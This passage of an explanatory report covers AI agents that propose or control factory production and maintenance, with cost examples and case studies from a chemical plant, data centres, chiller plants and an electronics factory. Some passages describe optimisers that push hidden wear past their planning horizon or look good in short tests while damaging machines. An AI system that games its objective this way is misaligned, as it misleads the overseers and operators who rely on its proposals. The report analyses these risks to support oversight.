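Suppose a line makes 500 cases an hour at a margin of 10 euros a case, the figures Khelghati uses to price lost output. The rest of the example is invented. The line is 500 cases behind, and one of its bearings is wearing out. Overtime costs 600 euros an hour, a breakdown 20,000 euros and a new bearing 250 euros. The plant will fit the new bearing either now or after the shift, so every plan includes the 250 euros.

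| Plan | Overtime | Breakdown risk | Overtime cost (€) | Expected breakdown cost (€) | Part (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 10% faster for five hours | 0.5 hours | 9% | 300 | 1,800 | 250 | 2,350 |
| Keep normal speed | 1 hour | 4% | 600 | 800 | 250 | 1,650 |
| Replace the bearing now (40 minutes) | 1.67 hours | 0.2% | 1,000 | 40 | 250 | 1,290 |

Running faster recovers 250 cases and saves half an hour of overtime, but it raises the expected cost of breakdowns by more than three times what it saves in overtime. Stopping for 40 minutes puts the line another 333 cases behind, but it is still the cheapest plan because it removes almost all of the breakdown risk.

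That result depends on the 4% breakdown risk. If the risk is p, running at normal speed costs 850 + 20,000p euros on average, so replacing the bearing now is cheaper only if p exceeds 2.2%. Few plants could tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk in their own records, because 100 similar shifts would produce about two breakdowns at 2% and four at 4%, and luck could easily reverse that order.

A limit on overtime can change which option costs least. Suppose the crew can stay only one extra hour, and the plant loses the sale of any case it hasn't made by then. After a 40-minute stop, the line recovers 500 of the 833 missing cases and loses 333, worth about 3,330 euros. This brings the cost of replacing the bearing now to about 4,220 euros, while running at normal speed still costs 1,650. The breakdown risk at normal speed would have to exceed about 17% for replacement to cost less. If the customer would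 accept the 333 cases a day late, the plant would avoid most of the 3,330-euro loss.

These totals are averages that no single shift will match. At normal speed, the plant pays 850 euros in 96 shifts out of 100 and 20,850 in the other four. A maintenance lead who accepts the early replacement will usually find later that waiting would have been 400 euros cheaper, so a good rule can look bad for months.

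Plant managers may also care more about bad shifts than average ones. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that several researchers have moved from expected cost to criteria that give extra weight to rare, expensive outcomes.

A plant can compare its options by the average cost of the worst 5% of shifts. With overtime capped at one hour, that average is 16,850 euros for running at normal speed and about 4,980 euros for replacing the bearing now. A plant that used this criterion would replace the bearing even with the cap.

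### Adjusting the speed to the machine's condition

The example compares three fixed plans, but a line can change speed many times before a repair. uit het Broek, Teunter and colleagues (2020), in *Condition-Based Production Planning*, study a machine whose next maintenance date is already fixed. Sensors measure its wear, and it fails if the wear passes a limit. Wear builds up at a rate that depends on the production rate u, which runs from 0 (idle) to 1 (full speed):

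g(u) = g_min + (g_max − g_min) × u^α

The bearing formula corresponds to α = 1 if the load stays constant and α = 4 if the load rises in proportion to speed. The exponent largely determines the best policy:

- If α is above 1, the last bit of speed causes the most wear. The machine should run at a steady, slightly reduced speed that just gets it to the maintenance date.
- If α is below 1, moderate speeds cause almost as much wear as full speed. The machine should run flat out and then switch off.
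- If α is exactly 1 and wear is predictable, it makes no difference when the machine slows down, as long as it lasts until maintenance.

In the main numerical example, with α = 3 and random wear, adjusting the speed reduced the chance of failure from 16.81% at constant full speed to 1.66%. Output fell by only 0.6%, because the machine slowed down only when it was wearing unusually fast. Total cost, meaning maintenance plus the revenue lost compared with a machine that never stops, fell by 18.9% in this example and by up to 50% in others. Profit in the main example rose by about 8%.

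The gains shrink when wear comes in large, sudden jumps, because slowing down can't prevent a failure that arrives without warning. The model also assumes that the sensors measure wear perfectly and that the level of wear at which the machine fails is known. A much simpler rule, which ignores randomness but treats the machine as slightly more worn than it is, did nearly as well as the best policy. An operator could understand that rule, which is a good reason to prefer it.

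When a machine is almost certain to fail before its maintenance date, protecting it is no longer worthwhile, and the model's best policy can be to speed it up again and get as much output as possible. This advice would look strange to an operator. An operator who rejected it might well be right, because the model assigns the same cost to every failure, whereas a gearbox that seizes at full speed may cause more damage than one that seizes at half speed.

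Drent, Drent and Arts (2023), in *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems*, prove similar rules for machines that wear through random shocks. The machine should slow down as it gets closer to failure and speed up as planned maintenance approaches, since it has less time left to fail. Adjusting the speed this way raised profit by 50% on average over the best constant speed, across a wide range of numerical settings. Choosing the maintenance interval and the speed rule together, instead of one after the other, raised profit by 21%. Their method can also learn how fast an individual machine wears while it runs, which helps because machines of the same model often wear at different rates.

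Drent and colleagues say their work fits plants that produce for stock, where order deadlines don't drive production. The bottling line has an order due at 8 p.m., so any output lost to a slowdown must be made up through overtime or on another line, or the order will be late. Uit Het Broek, Teunter and colleagues (2021) examine shifting output between machines in *Joint condition-based maintenance and load-sharing optimization*, with two interchangeable machines that share a production target. A plant with a second bottling line could move part of the order there while the worn gearbox runs slowly.

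Because sensors may not reveal the machine's true condition, Xu and colleagues' software estimates how likely the bearing is to be in each of several stages of wear. It then chooses one of three speeds or a replacement. Over 500 simulations, its average reward was 14,617, compared with 11,127 for always running at the lowest speed and −9,213 for always running at the highest.

Their policy, however, runs a healthy bearing slowly and a worn one fast, the opposite of what the other two groups recommend. It does so because of the failure rates they estimated from the test data. For a bearing in the last stage before failure, the estimated chance of failing in the next cycle is 89% at the lowest speed and 28% at the highest. Speed alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The lowest speed in the data was paired with the heaviest load, and the data list only one bearing life per speed, so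 the estimates may reflect the load or one weak bearing. An agent using these estimates would propose speeding up a gearbox that is about to fail, and the proposal would look profitable in any simulation that used the same numbers.

### Planning maintenance and production together

If a plant can also move the maintenance date, it has less need to slow down. *Joint Condition-based Maintenance and Condition-based Production Optimization* (uit het Broek, Teunter and colleagues, 2019) compares four strategies for one machine. In the paper's main example, a planned repair costs 20, a repair after failure costs 100, and arranging either takes five periods.

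| Strategy | Average cost per period | Output, share of maximum | Average periods between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maintenance dates, full speed | 0.562 | 99.5% | 995 |
| Fixed dates, adjustable speed | 0.424 | 92.2% | 6,365 |
| Flexible dates, full speed | 0.409 | 99.9% | 2,456 |
| Flexible dates, adjustable speed | 0.379 | 97.7% | 4,526 |

Adjusting the speed saves 25%, adjusting the maintenance date saves 27%, and doing both saves 33%. Adjusting only the speed makes failures least frequent but reduces output by almost 8%, which a plant with full order books may not be able to spare. Adjusting only the date keeps output at its maximum, but the machine fails about 2.6 times as often.

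The best choice depends mostly on how quickly the plant can arrange a repair. If a technician and a spare bearing are always on hand, flexible repair dates alone save 34%, and adjusting the speed adds almost nothing. If a repair takes 42 periods to arrange, flexible dates save nothing, and only the speed adjustment helps. An agent that proposes lower speeds is therefore most valuable in plants that wait a long time for parts. For a common bearing, keeping a spare may be cheaper.

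Li and colleagues extend joint planning to a whole line. The simulated line assembles 150 battery packs a day on seven machines. One program chooses the maintenance hours for the next day, with at most two jobs at once between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Another sets each machine's output hour by hour as the price of electricity changes. Wear links the two plans because each unit a machine processes lowers its health, and a machine in poor health works more slowly and uses more power. The maintenance plan stays fixed during the day because the crews and parts are already in place.

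Over five simulated days, total cost was 23.7% lower than under a fixed maintenance plan. Energy cost fell by 5.4%, and maintenance time fell from 20 hours to 13. Almost all of the saving comes from the maintenance hours, at $100 each, but the 20-hour figure looks doubtful. The fixed plan gives two machines an hour of maintenance each per day, which is 10 hours over five days. With 10 hours, the fixed plan would have cost about $2,230, less than the new plan's $2,470. The fixed plan is also a weak baseline because it services only the first and last machines, and neither limits the line's output. The model also leaves out sudden breakdowns, which account for much of the cost in the three-plan example.

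Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which software learns a scheduling policy by trial and error in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) applies it to a simulated coating process with breakdowns and set-up times that depend on the order of jobs. Simple scheduling rules tend to do well on either set-up time or due dates and worse on the other, while the learned policy did reasonably well on both. But it was sensitive to its training settings and has not yet been compared with human planners.

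### What overtime and faster lines do to workers

All these models treat labour as a cost or a limit on hours. The 600 euros in the three-plan example is the crew's pay for an extra hour and doesn't account for fatigue or injuries. Insurance Journal (2005) reported on a US study in which employees who worked overtime were 61% more likely to have a work-related injury or illness than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, gender, industry and job. Working at least 12 hours a day was associated with a 37% higher risk, and working at least 60 hours a week with a 23% higher risk.

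People who work overtime may differ from their colleagues in ways the study didn't measure, so overtime may not have caused the whole difference. Later research supports a higher risk more clearly for days of more than 12 hours and weeks of more than 55 hours than for ordinary overtime, but even that evidence is not strong. *The Effect of Long Working Hours and Overtime on Occupational Health* (Wong, Chan and Ngan, 2019) combined two decades of studies and found that people who worked long hours had about 25% higher odds of health problems. The most serious harm builds up over years. People who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of dying from a stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who work 35 to 40, according to Safety+Health's *Long working hours kill 745,000 people a year, WHO and ILO estimate*.

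Adding the cost of injuries to the price of overtime would not change how much overtime the optimiser proposes, according to a rough calculation. Suppose 3 in 100 workers are injured each year, an injury costs the plant 40,000 euros, and overtime raises the risk by the full 61%. If a crew of eight each work 250 hours of overtime a year, the extra injuries cost about 23 euros for each hour the crew works overtime. In the three-plan example, the price of overtime would have to rise by 540 euros an hour before normal speed became as cheap as replacing the bearing now. A firm limit on each person's daily and weekly hours protects the crew better, and the software needs to count the hours they have already worked that week.

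Faster lines can also strain the people who work on them. The best evidence comes from slaughterhouses, where the work is more manual than on most bottling lines. The US Department of Agriculture's food safety agency, FSIS, hired researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, to study the question, according to its *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)*. The poultry study enrolled 1,047 workers at eleven plants running at 140 to 175 birds a minute, according to EHS Today's *Poultry, Swine Plants Need to Reduce Injuries Says Secretary Su*. The researchers found an increased risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, joints and tendons) in 81% of poultry workers and 46% of pork workers. But line speed was not the leading factor, according to MEAT+POULTRY's *FSIS publishes new details on line speeds, worker safety risks* (2025).

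The piece rate, the number of pieces each worker handles per minute, was a better predictor than line speed. Faunalytics' *Pig Slaughterhouses Put U.S. Workers At Risk* reports that, across six pork plants, each extra 100 pigs an hour raised the odds of moderate to severe upper-body pain by 31%. Yet the measured risk of musculoskeletal disorders rose with line speed at one plant, fell at another and did not change significantly at the other four. The plant where it fell had a thorough ergonomics programme and gave each worker less to do. Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk* quotes the department's advice to lower the piece rate by adding staff or slowing particular jobs.

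Injury records are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. In the California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026), plants with permission to run at 175 birds a minute instead of 140 had higher injury rates in every year from 2017 to 2023. The permissions began in 2018, so the higher rate in 2017 means these plants were already more dangerous, or better at recording injuries, before their lines sped up. In 2023, repetitive motion caused 17% of production workers' injuries at the faster plants and 8% at the others.

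An agent can take this into account if it knows how many people work at each station. Suppose five people stack the 500 cases an hour by hand, 100 each. If the line runs 10% faster, each person stacks 110, or about 92 if a sixth person joins them. The plan that runs the line faster for five hours doesn't include the number of cases per person, so the software doesn't account for the extra lifting. Limiting how many pieces each worker handles per hour at each manual station would fix that and help the workers more than a general speed limit.

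### Maintenance that the plan puts off

If planning stops at 8 p.m., the agent gains nothing by leaving the machines in good condition for the night shift. Five hours at 10% more speed and 10% more load use up as much bearing life as 7.3 hours of normal running. In the three-plan example, that doesn't matter for the worn bearing, which the plant is about to replace. But every other bearing on the line also loses an extra 2.3 hours of life, and the 2,350 euros doesn't include that wear. If the agent makes the same choice every day, breakdowns increase months later and nobody connects the increase with the daily proposals.

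Li and colleagues require every machine to finish the day with at least 60% of its full health. This prevents the worst wear, but an optimiser could still let a machine fall from 100% to 60% and count the decline as a saving. A better method is to put a price on wear. If a 250-euro bearing normally lasts 10,000 hours, each hour of use costs 2.5 cents for the part alone, and more once the plant adds fitting and lost production. The software can then include the cost of wear in each plan, whenever the plan ends.

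### Who sets the weights?

In the research models, the designers choose the weights. Li and colleagues weight missed deliveries at 100,000 and energy costs at 1, so their software will incur almost any energy cost to avoid a late battery pack. That may suit a car factory that keeps no stock, but it would be a poor choice for a plant with a full warehouse.

In a working plant, accounting would supply the margin on a case, the maintenance lead would estimate the cost of a breakdown, and the planner would say whether a late case is a lost sale. For ProdLine, Khelghati names people to approve each plan but nobody to approve changes to the table of speed and overtime limits. A single edit to the overtime limit reversed the recommendation in the three-plan example and can do the same on every future shift, so such an edit deserves at least as much scrutiny as any one plan.

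Someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets, even if it is only a programmer who leaves the weights equal, but suppliers sometimes describe their systems as if nobody did. In an October 2025 interview with IIoT World, Omid Givehchi, a technology adviser at the company ATELIC, described separate agents for energy, uptime and quality that negotiate until they find a balance, without manual tuning. He gave no figures and didn't explain who decides how much downtime a given energy saving is worth. With reinforcement learning, that choice is even harder to find, because the weights shape the policy during training, and changing them usually means training it again.

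Operators rarely need the full list of weights, but they need to know which numbers the proposal depends on. For the worn bearing, two lines on the screen would be enough: "Replacing now is cheaper if the breakdown risk at normal speed is above 2.2%; the estimate is 4%" and "This plan needs 1 hour 40 minutes of overtime." The operator may have heard the bearing and can tell the maintenance lead whether 4% seems too low. She also knows whether the crew can stay that long.

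## What have plants done with AI proposals so far?

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, spent six months typing an AI's proposals into the control system before the plant let the AI move the valves itself. Google had already made the same change in how it cooled its data centres. Siemens now uses AI agents for production planning at one of its German factories, where the agents present options for planners to weigh.

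### Two valves in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady, because swings can spoil the product, and save steam by heating the column with as much waste heat as possible.

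The plant had tried to automate the valves with conventional control software and failed, partly because changes in the weather upset the column. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, plant staff recall a heavy workload and say everyone wanted to automate the job. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company had deliberately left alone the controllers that already worked well.

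The AI learned to run the valves by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At each step, the software reads the state of the process, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures the result. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, until the expected total reward is as large as possible:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. For the column, the state includes the liquid level, and an action is a pair of valve settings. For example, a reward might subtract 1 point for each tonne of steam used and 10 points for each percentage point between the level and its target. The software would then let the level move one percentage point further from its target whenever that saved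 more than ten tonnes of steam. In a press release about the project (Yokogawa, 2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the algorithm, calls reward function design the key to reinforcement learning.

Trial and error on the real column would have spoiled a lot of butadiene, so the engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the software there. They then checked the software's decisions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they couldn't explain what it did, or if the energy saving looked doubtful, they trained it again.

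The AI then ran in advisory mode for six months, proposing valve settings, and the operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that allowed about 17,500 comparisons between the AI's choice and an operator's own. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how many proposals the operators rejected, which another plant would probably want to know before copying the method.

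On 17 January 2022, the plant switched to closed-loop mode. The AI ran the two valves continuously for 35 days. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Fixed rules limited the settings the AI could choose, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control.

Operators were less relaxed about the test than that record suggests. One of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that several operators phoned him during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They asked even though they were allowed to stop it. An operator who knows that stopping the AI will end a record attempt may hesitate longer than one on an ordinary shift, so a plant that tests an AI this way should tell its operators beforehand that nobody will hold a stop against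 them.

The first test also covered only five weeks of winter. In a longer test that began in April 2022, the AI coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year and with daily changes in the raw material. It used about 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to hold the level in this column, so the plant as a whole saved much less than 40%. The manual control was also done by operators who, as one of them pointed out, can't move two valves at the same time. The AI would save less on a column that already had good automatic control.

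ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, and by 2026 it had run for more than four years, including the tests. According to Sakura, the model itself caused no problems in that time. Yokogawa reports that the same model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but also that an improved version started up after a shutdown in 2022. These may have been different shutdowns, but if they were the same one, the claim that the model keeps working after changes to the plant is weaker.

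All the published results come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Four years of daily use is still better evidence than most suppliers can offer, since a plant would probably not keep an AI that regularly spoiled its product. The AI keeps the level within about 5% of the target, and the staff hope to reach 2%.

### Google's operators ask to stop typing

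*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could have the savings without the manual work.

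By 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets the safety limits and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

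- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is keeping to the safety limits.
- If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
- That switch is gradual, so the equipment doesn't get a sudden jolt.
- Two layers of checks, one in the cloud and one on site, test every action before it takes effect.
- The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
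- The AI estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions it isn't confident about.
- Conventional rules stand ready to run the cooling if the AI is off.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

In the first nine months of direct control, the energy saving per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with the period before the AI. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data. The number of training examples did rise steadily over those months, but other things that improve with time, such as the engineers' experience with the system, could also explain the growth.

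The 30% saving is lower than the 40% in the 2016 headline, even though the AI no longer had to wait for a person to enter its settings. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Google also deliberately limited the AI to a narrower range of settings once it acted directly, and accepted smaller savings as a result. A plant's savings could easily fall after it stops requiring operators to approve the AI's proposals.

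### Cooling after Google

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports later tests of the same approach on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The software controlled the chillers, which cool water for air conditioning. Energy use was 9% lower on the campus and 13% lower in the mixed-use building than under rules that engineers had tuned shortly before the test.

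Those savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison behind them is much better. The AI and the old rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every switch, so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The savings grew during this test too, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed.

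Their description also shows how such software uses its own uncertainty. Every five minutes, it generates about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks, trained separately on the same data, predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on quantities that have a limit, such as a water temperature. The software keeps a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 10 °C and α is 2. A combination with a predicted temperature of 9 °C passes if σ is 0.3 but fails if σ is 0.8. Among the combinations that pass, the software usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it tries a less certain one on purpose, to collect new data. A plant that wants its AI to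 keep learning has to tolerate some of these experiments.

Such experiments are necessary because years of records from a well-run plant can be nearly useless for training. The old rules had always produced similar settings, so the records contained little about what other settings would do. Luo and colleagues found that their networks often predicted energy use from the weather and demand alone. These predictions looked accurate but couldn't help anyone choose settings. To catch this, the team changed one setting slightly, for example by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checked whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers would expect. Similarly, if a bottling line has run at 200 bottles a minute for years, its records would give an agent little information about running at 170.

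Writing down the limits was hard as well. The campus and building managers could recognize a problem when they saw it, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, so the engineers and managers had to work out which ones they really needed.

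*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two tests as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but classes them as field experiments rather than a lasting roll-out. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a primary source showing that Google used reinforcement learning rather than a more conventional predictive controller. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. For a plant, the label matters less than the fact that both systems predict each option's effects and then choose among the options within the limits.

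### Accepted changes at a vaccine plant

Jim Gao, a co-author of both Google announcements, later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for cooling, according to Data Phoenix. One of its first customers was the American drug maker Merck, which makes vaccines at a site in West Point, Pennsylvania. Four connected plants supply chilled water to the whole site, and cooling uses almost 20% of its energy.

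In spring 2021, Merck tried the AI in advisory mode at one of the four plants for a month. Staff reviewed the AI's new setpoints and applied the ones they accepted. When they rejected a change, they told Phaidra why, and the company used the reasons to improve the agent. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) reports 16.2% less energy use than under the plant's own control rules, 70.5% better temperature stability and 50.9% less unnecessary equipment running time.

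In this documented case, staff accepted an AI's changes to running machines and the outcome was measured. Like the proposed speed change on the bottling line, the changes were easy to reverse. However, changing a chiller's setpoint doesn't affect how fast anyone has to work or how many bottles the plant has ready by 8 p.m. The result also covers only one plant for one month of mild weather, and Phaidra sells the product.

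Merck then moved to closed-loop mode at all four plants. By the end of 2022, the AI was in control 84% of the time on average, and conventional controls ran the plants the rest of the time. Operators could switch back at any time, for instance to work on a machine. Energy use fell, but by less than in the trial. Phaidra and Merck attribute the smaller reduction to the connections between the plants, since each agent had been improving its own plant without regard to the other three. In early 2023, Phaidra added a fifth agent to divide the cooling among the plants. Phaidra reports further improvement but gives no new percentage.

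As at Google, the highest published figure came from the advisory stage. Four agents that each do well alone can still work against each other, and a trial at a single plant would never reveal this. The same could happen in a factory where one agent slows the filler to protect a gearbox while another speeds up the labelling machine to finish an order.

Merck KGaA, a German company, lets AI directly run the chillers, cooling towers and pumps at its headquarters in Darmstadt. The site used 21% less electricity for cooling over three months, according to PharmTech's *Merck KGaA Reduced Cooling Energy by 21% Through AI Use* (2026).

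Phaidra, which already had experience of direct control, has also developed an adviser. In October 2026, the data-centre operator Aligned began to install Phaidra's newer product, Prism, across its sites. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Prism reads data from the cooling and power systems, looks for early signs of trouble and answers staff's questions, but can't change a setting. An adviser makes sense here because finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault is much less repetitive than trimming a water temperature every five minutes.

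### Rush orders in Erlangen

The most detailed recent example of AI-proposed schedules comes from Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The factory, which employs about 1,000 people, makes more than a thousand different products a year, so a rush order can disrupt many other jobs. Planners used to rely on experience to balance capacity, materials, delivery dates and production lines.

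In October 2026, Siemens presented an AI agent that helps production planners. When a new order arrives, the agent generates several production plans and shows planners how each would affect the factory's performance figures. Before using a plan, the factory tests it on a digital twin, a simulation of the entire plant. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent runs on a language model and uses the company's Factory Operations Blueprint, a template for connecting AI agents to a factory's existing data and tools. For a rush order, it runs simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-up, so planners no longer have to look up each of these in a different system.

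Siemens and NVIDIA say the system can cut costs by up to 20%. They present this best-case figure as the system's potential, not as a result from Erlangen. The work at Erlangen has still gone further than ProdLine CoPilot, the Databricks demonstration, because they tested their applications in a working factory.

The digital twin is a useful check, but it can only catch errors it doesn't share with the agent. If both use a changeover time of 20 minutes from the same table and the real changeover takes 45, the simulation will confirm a plan the factory can't keep. Planners who know the line may notice the error. It would help if Siemens compared the simulated finishing times with the real ones and published the difference.

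When developers set up a system from NVIDIA's template, they decide which of the agents' decisions need an operator's review. In NVIDIA's example, an inspection camera on a circuit-board line raises an alert. One agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to take it to a repair station, and a third looks for the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. Moving one board to a repair station does little harm if the alert is false, but changing the machine that made it could affect every later board, and the agent only recommends that change.

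### Approving data instead of machine settings

At some companies, people approve AI proposals about how factory data is handled rather than about machine settings. HighByte makes software that collects data from factory machines and converts it to a consistent format for other programs, including AI agents. Its own AI agent proposes changes to the software's configuration, such as how a machine's data reaches another system. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article HighByte sponsored, describes a setting with three positions: manual, AI-assisted and fully autonomous. In the AI-assisted position, the AI proposes about 80% of the configuration work, and a person accepts or rejects each change. HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, says of the autonomous position, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

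Projects at two of HighByte's customers involve retrieving or preparing data, which is far from controlling a machine. At the drug company Bayer, an AI agent retrieves production reports that staff previously had to enter a clean room to get. The agent can see only the data available through tools that engineers wrote for it. The eye-care company Alcon used HighByte's software to prepare data for predictive maintenance and quality monitoring across a contact-lens plant. The work took less than a month, while Alcon's engineers had expected it to take a year with older methods.

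A mistake in such a configuration doesn't move a valve, but it can last much longer than a bad setpoint. If the AI assigns one gearbox's vibration sensor to another, every later warning from that sensor will be for the wrong machine, and the technician will open a healthy gearbox while the worn one keeps running. Reviewing the change once can prevent months of bad proposals, which makes it a much better use of a person's time than approving a valve position that the software will replace 15 minutes later.

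IIoT World gives a different reason for keeping people in charge: a language model asked the same question a thousand times will answer it differently, and probably wrongly, at least once. This is a fair objection to letting a language model change settings unchecked, but it applies less to the software at ENEOS Materials or Google, which computes settings from sensor readings within fixed limits. Even for language models the objection isn't conclusive, because in many jobs people make mistakes more often than once in a thousand decisions.

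### How many plants let AI act without approval?

Surveys from 2026 give only a rough idea of what plants have done with AI proposals. In November, the measurement-technology company Hexagon published answers from 3,600 managers and other decision-makers in six markets. Overall, 24% said their companies had reached high or full autonomy, ranging from 16% in the UK to 29% in China, according to Business Matters' *UK trails China on industrial autonomy, Hexagon survey finds* (2026). But a company can call itself highly autonomous because it has many robots with fixed programs, so these figures don't measure how often AI acts without approval. Respondents may also have overstated their companies' autonomy, since 70% said their industry was ahead of others in adopting autonomous technology.

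A Deloitte survey found that 18% of manufacturers used "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, while 40% used generative or agentic AI. Physical AI usually means robots and other machines that sense their surroundings, so the share with an AI that changes process settings by itself is probably below 18%. A manufacturer that has such an AI may use it on only one machine out of hundreds.

Rockwell Automation, which sells factory automation, says more than a third of operations are "augmented with AI" in 2026. That would include any operation where a screen shows an AI-generated warning. In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights*, also from 2026, 48% of manufacturers were still only piloting AI, compared with 34% of companies in all industries. Only 7% had a tested plan for an AI incident, so the rest may have a way to stop their AI but haven't tested what to do afterwards.

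Managers expect AI to gain much more autonomy soon. According to Smart Industry's *Study: 75% see AI as margin driver*, 74% of respondents in a 2025 study by Amazon's cloud business and the consultancy TCS expected AI agents to make between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions without human approval by 2028. Only 21% of respondents said their operations were fully ready for AI. Hexagon's respondents were more cautious and expected, on average, that half of operational decisions would be autonomous within ten years.

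### Why a valve is easier to hand over than a bearing

At the plants that gave AI direct control, conventional controls could take over at once, fixed limits kept the AI within a familiar range, and staff could switch it off. At ENEOS Materials and Google, the people who did the work also wanted to stop doing it. A plant could arrange most of these conditions for maintenance too, by keeping its old maintenance schedule as a fallback, limiting the number of repairs an AI may book each week, and letting the maintenance lead cancel any of them.

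A plant can't control how quickly results arrive. After a valve moves, the liquid level responds soon enough for an operator to correct it at the next adjustment. At the old manual pace, the 35-day test at Yokkaichi would have included 3,360 adjustments. If that many independent decisions pass without a serious error, the true error rate is very likely below about 0.09%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The real limit is higher because adjustments made in the same week share the same weather and raw material. The year-long test added so much because it covered a wider range of both.

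By comparison, the detector in the invented plant with 20 machines raises 59 alerts in 50 weeks. Even if an AI handled all 59 correctly, its true error rate could still be about 5%. The plant would need about 55 years to collect 3,360 alerts, and it would rarely learn which replacements had been necessary.

Fast feedback also makes a fair comparison possible. Luo and colleagues could switch between the AI and the old rules every day because the effects of one had mostly faded two hours after the other took over. A plant can't test maintenance proposals this way, because it wouldn't put a worn bearing back after replacing it. A company could instead let AI plan the maintenance on half of its machines and leave the other half to the maintenance lead, but it would need many similar machines and probably more than a year. This may be why the published result from Alcon is the software's setup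 time rather than the number of breakdowns prevented.

Slow results are a problem for the learning software as well. Suppose it makes a decision every 15 minutes and uses a discount factor of 0.99. A reward that arrives a day later, after 96 decisions, counts for 38% of its value. After 30 days it counts for less than a trillionth, so a policy that wrecks a gearbox in a month would score as well as one that protects it. A discount factor much closer to 1 would give the damage more weight, but the software would then have to work out which of the 2,880 decisions in those 30 days caused it.

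Luo and colleagues let their AI choose flow rates and temperatures every five minutes, but not the order in which the chillers switch on and off. That order determines how the running hours, and so the wear, are spread over the machines. The plant could change it only every few weeks, and the AI would have had to predict weeks ahead to keep the hours balanced.

A poorly chosen line speed can cause jams or badly placed labels within the hour, but the breakdowns from extra wear come months later. An AI that sets the line speed could therefore do very well in a 35-day test while wearing out the line. To catch the wear early, the plant would have to track each bearing's vibration during the test and compare the trend with that of the preceding months.

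## How well do language-model agents perform in control and maintenance tests?

Language-model agents start from general knowledge, unlike the software ENEOS Materials and Google used, which engineers had trained for one particular job. Researchers have tested these agents mostly in simulators and laboratories. The agents handle routine work well but are much less reliable when something unexpected happens. In one laboratory test, GPT-4o chose the right command in all 68 routine situations but only 13 of 32 exceptional ones.

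### Five control tests

Two of the tests involve keeping a process at its target. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tune the controller of a simulated line that pulls a long sheet of material over rollers, as in printing or coating.

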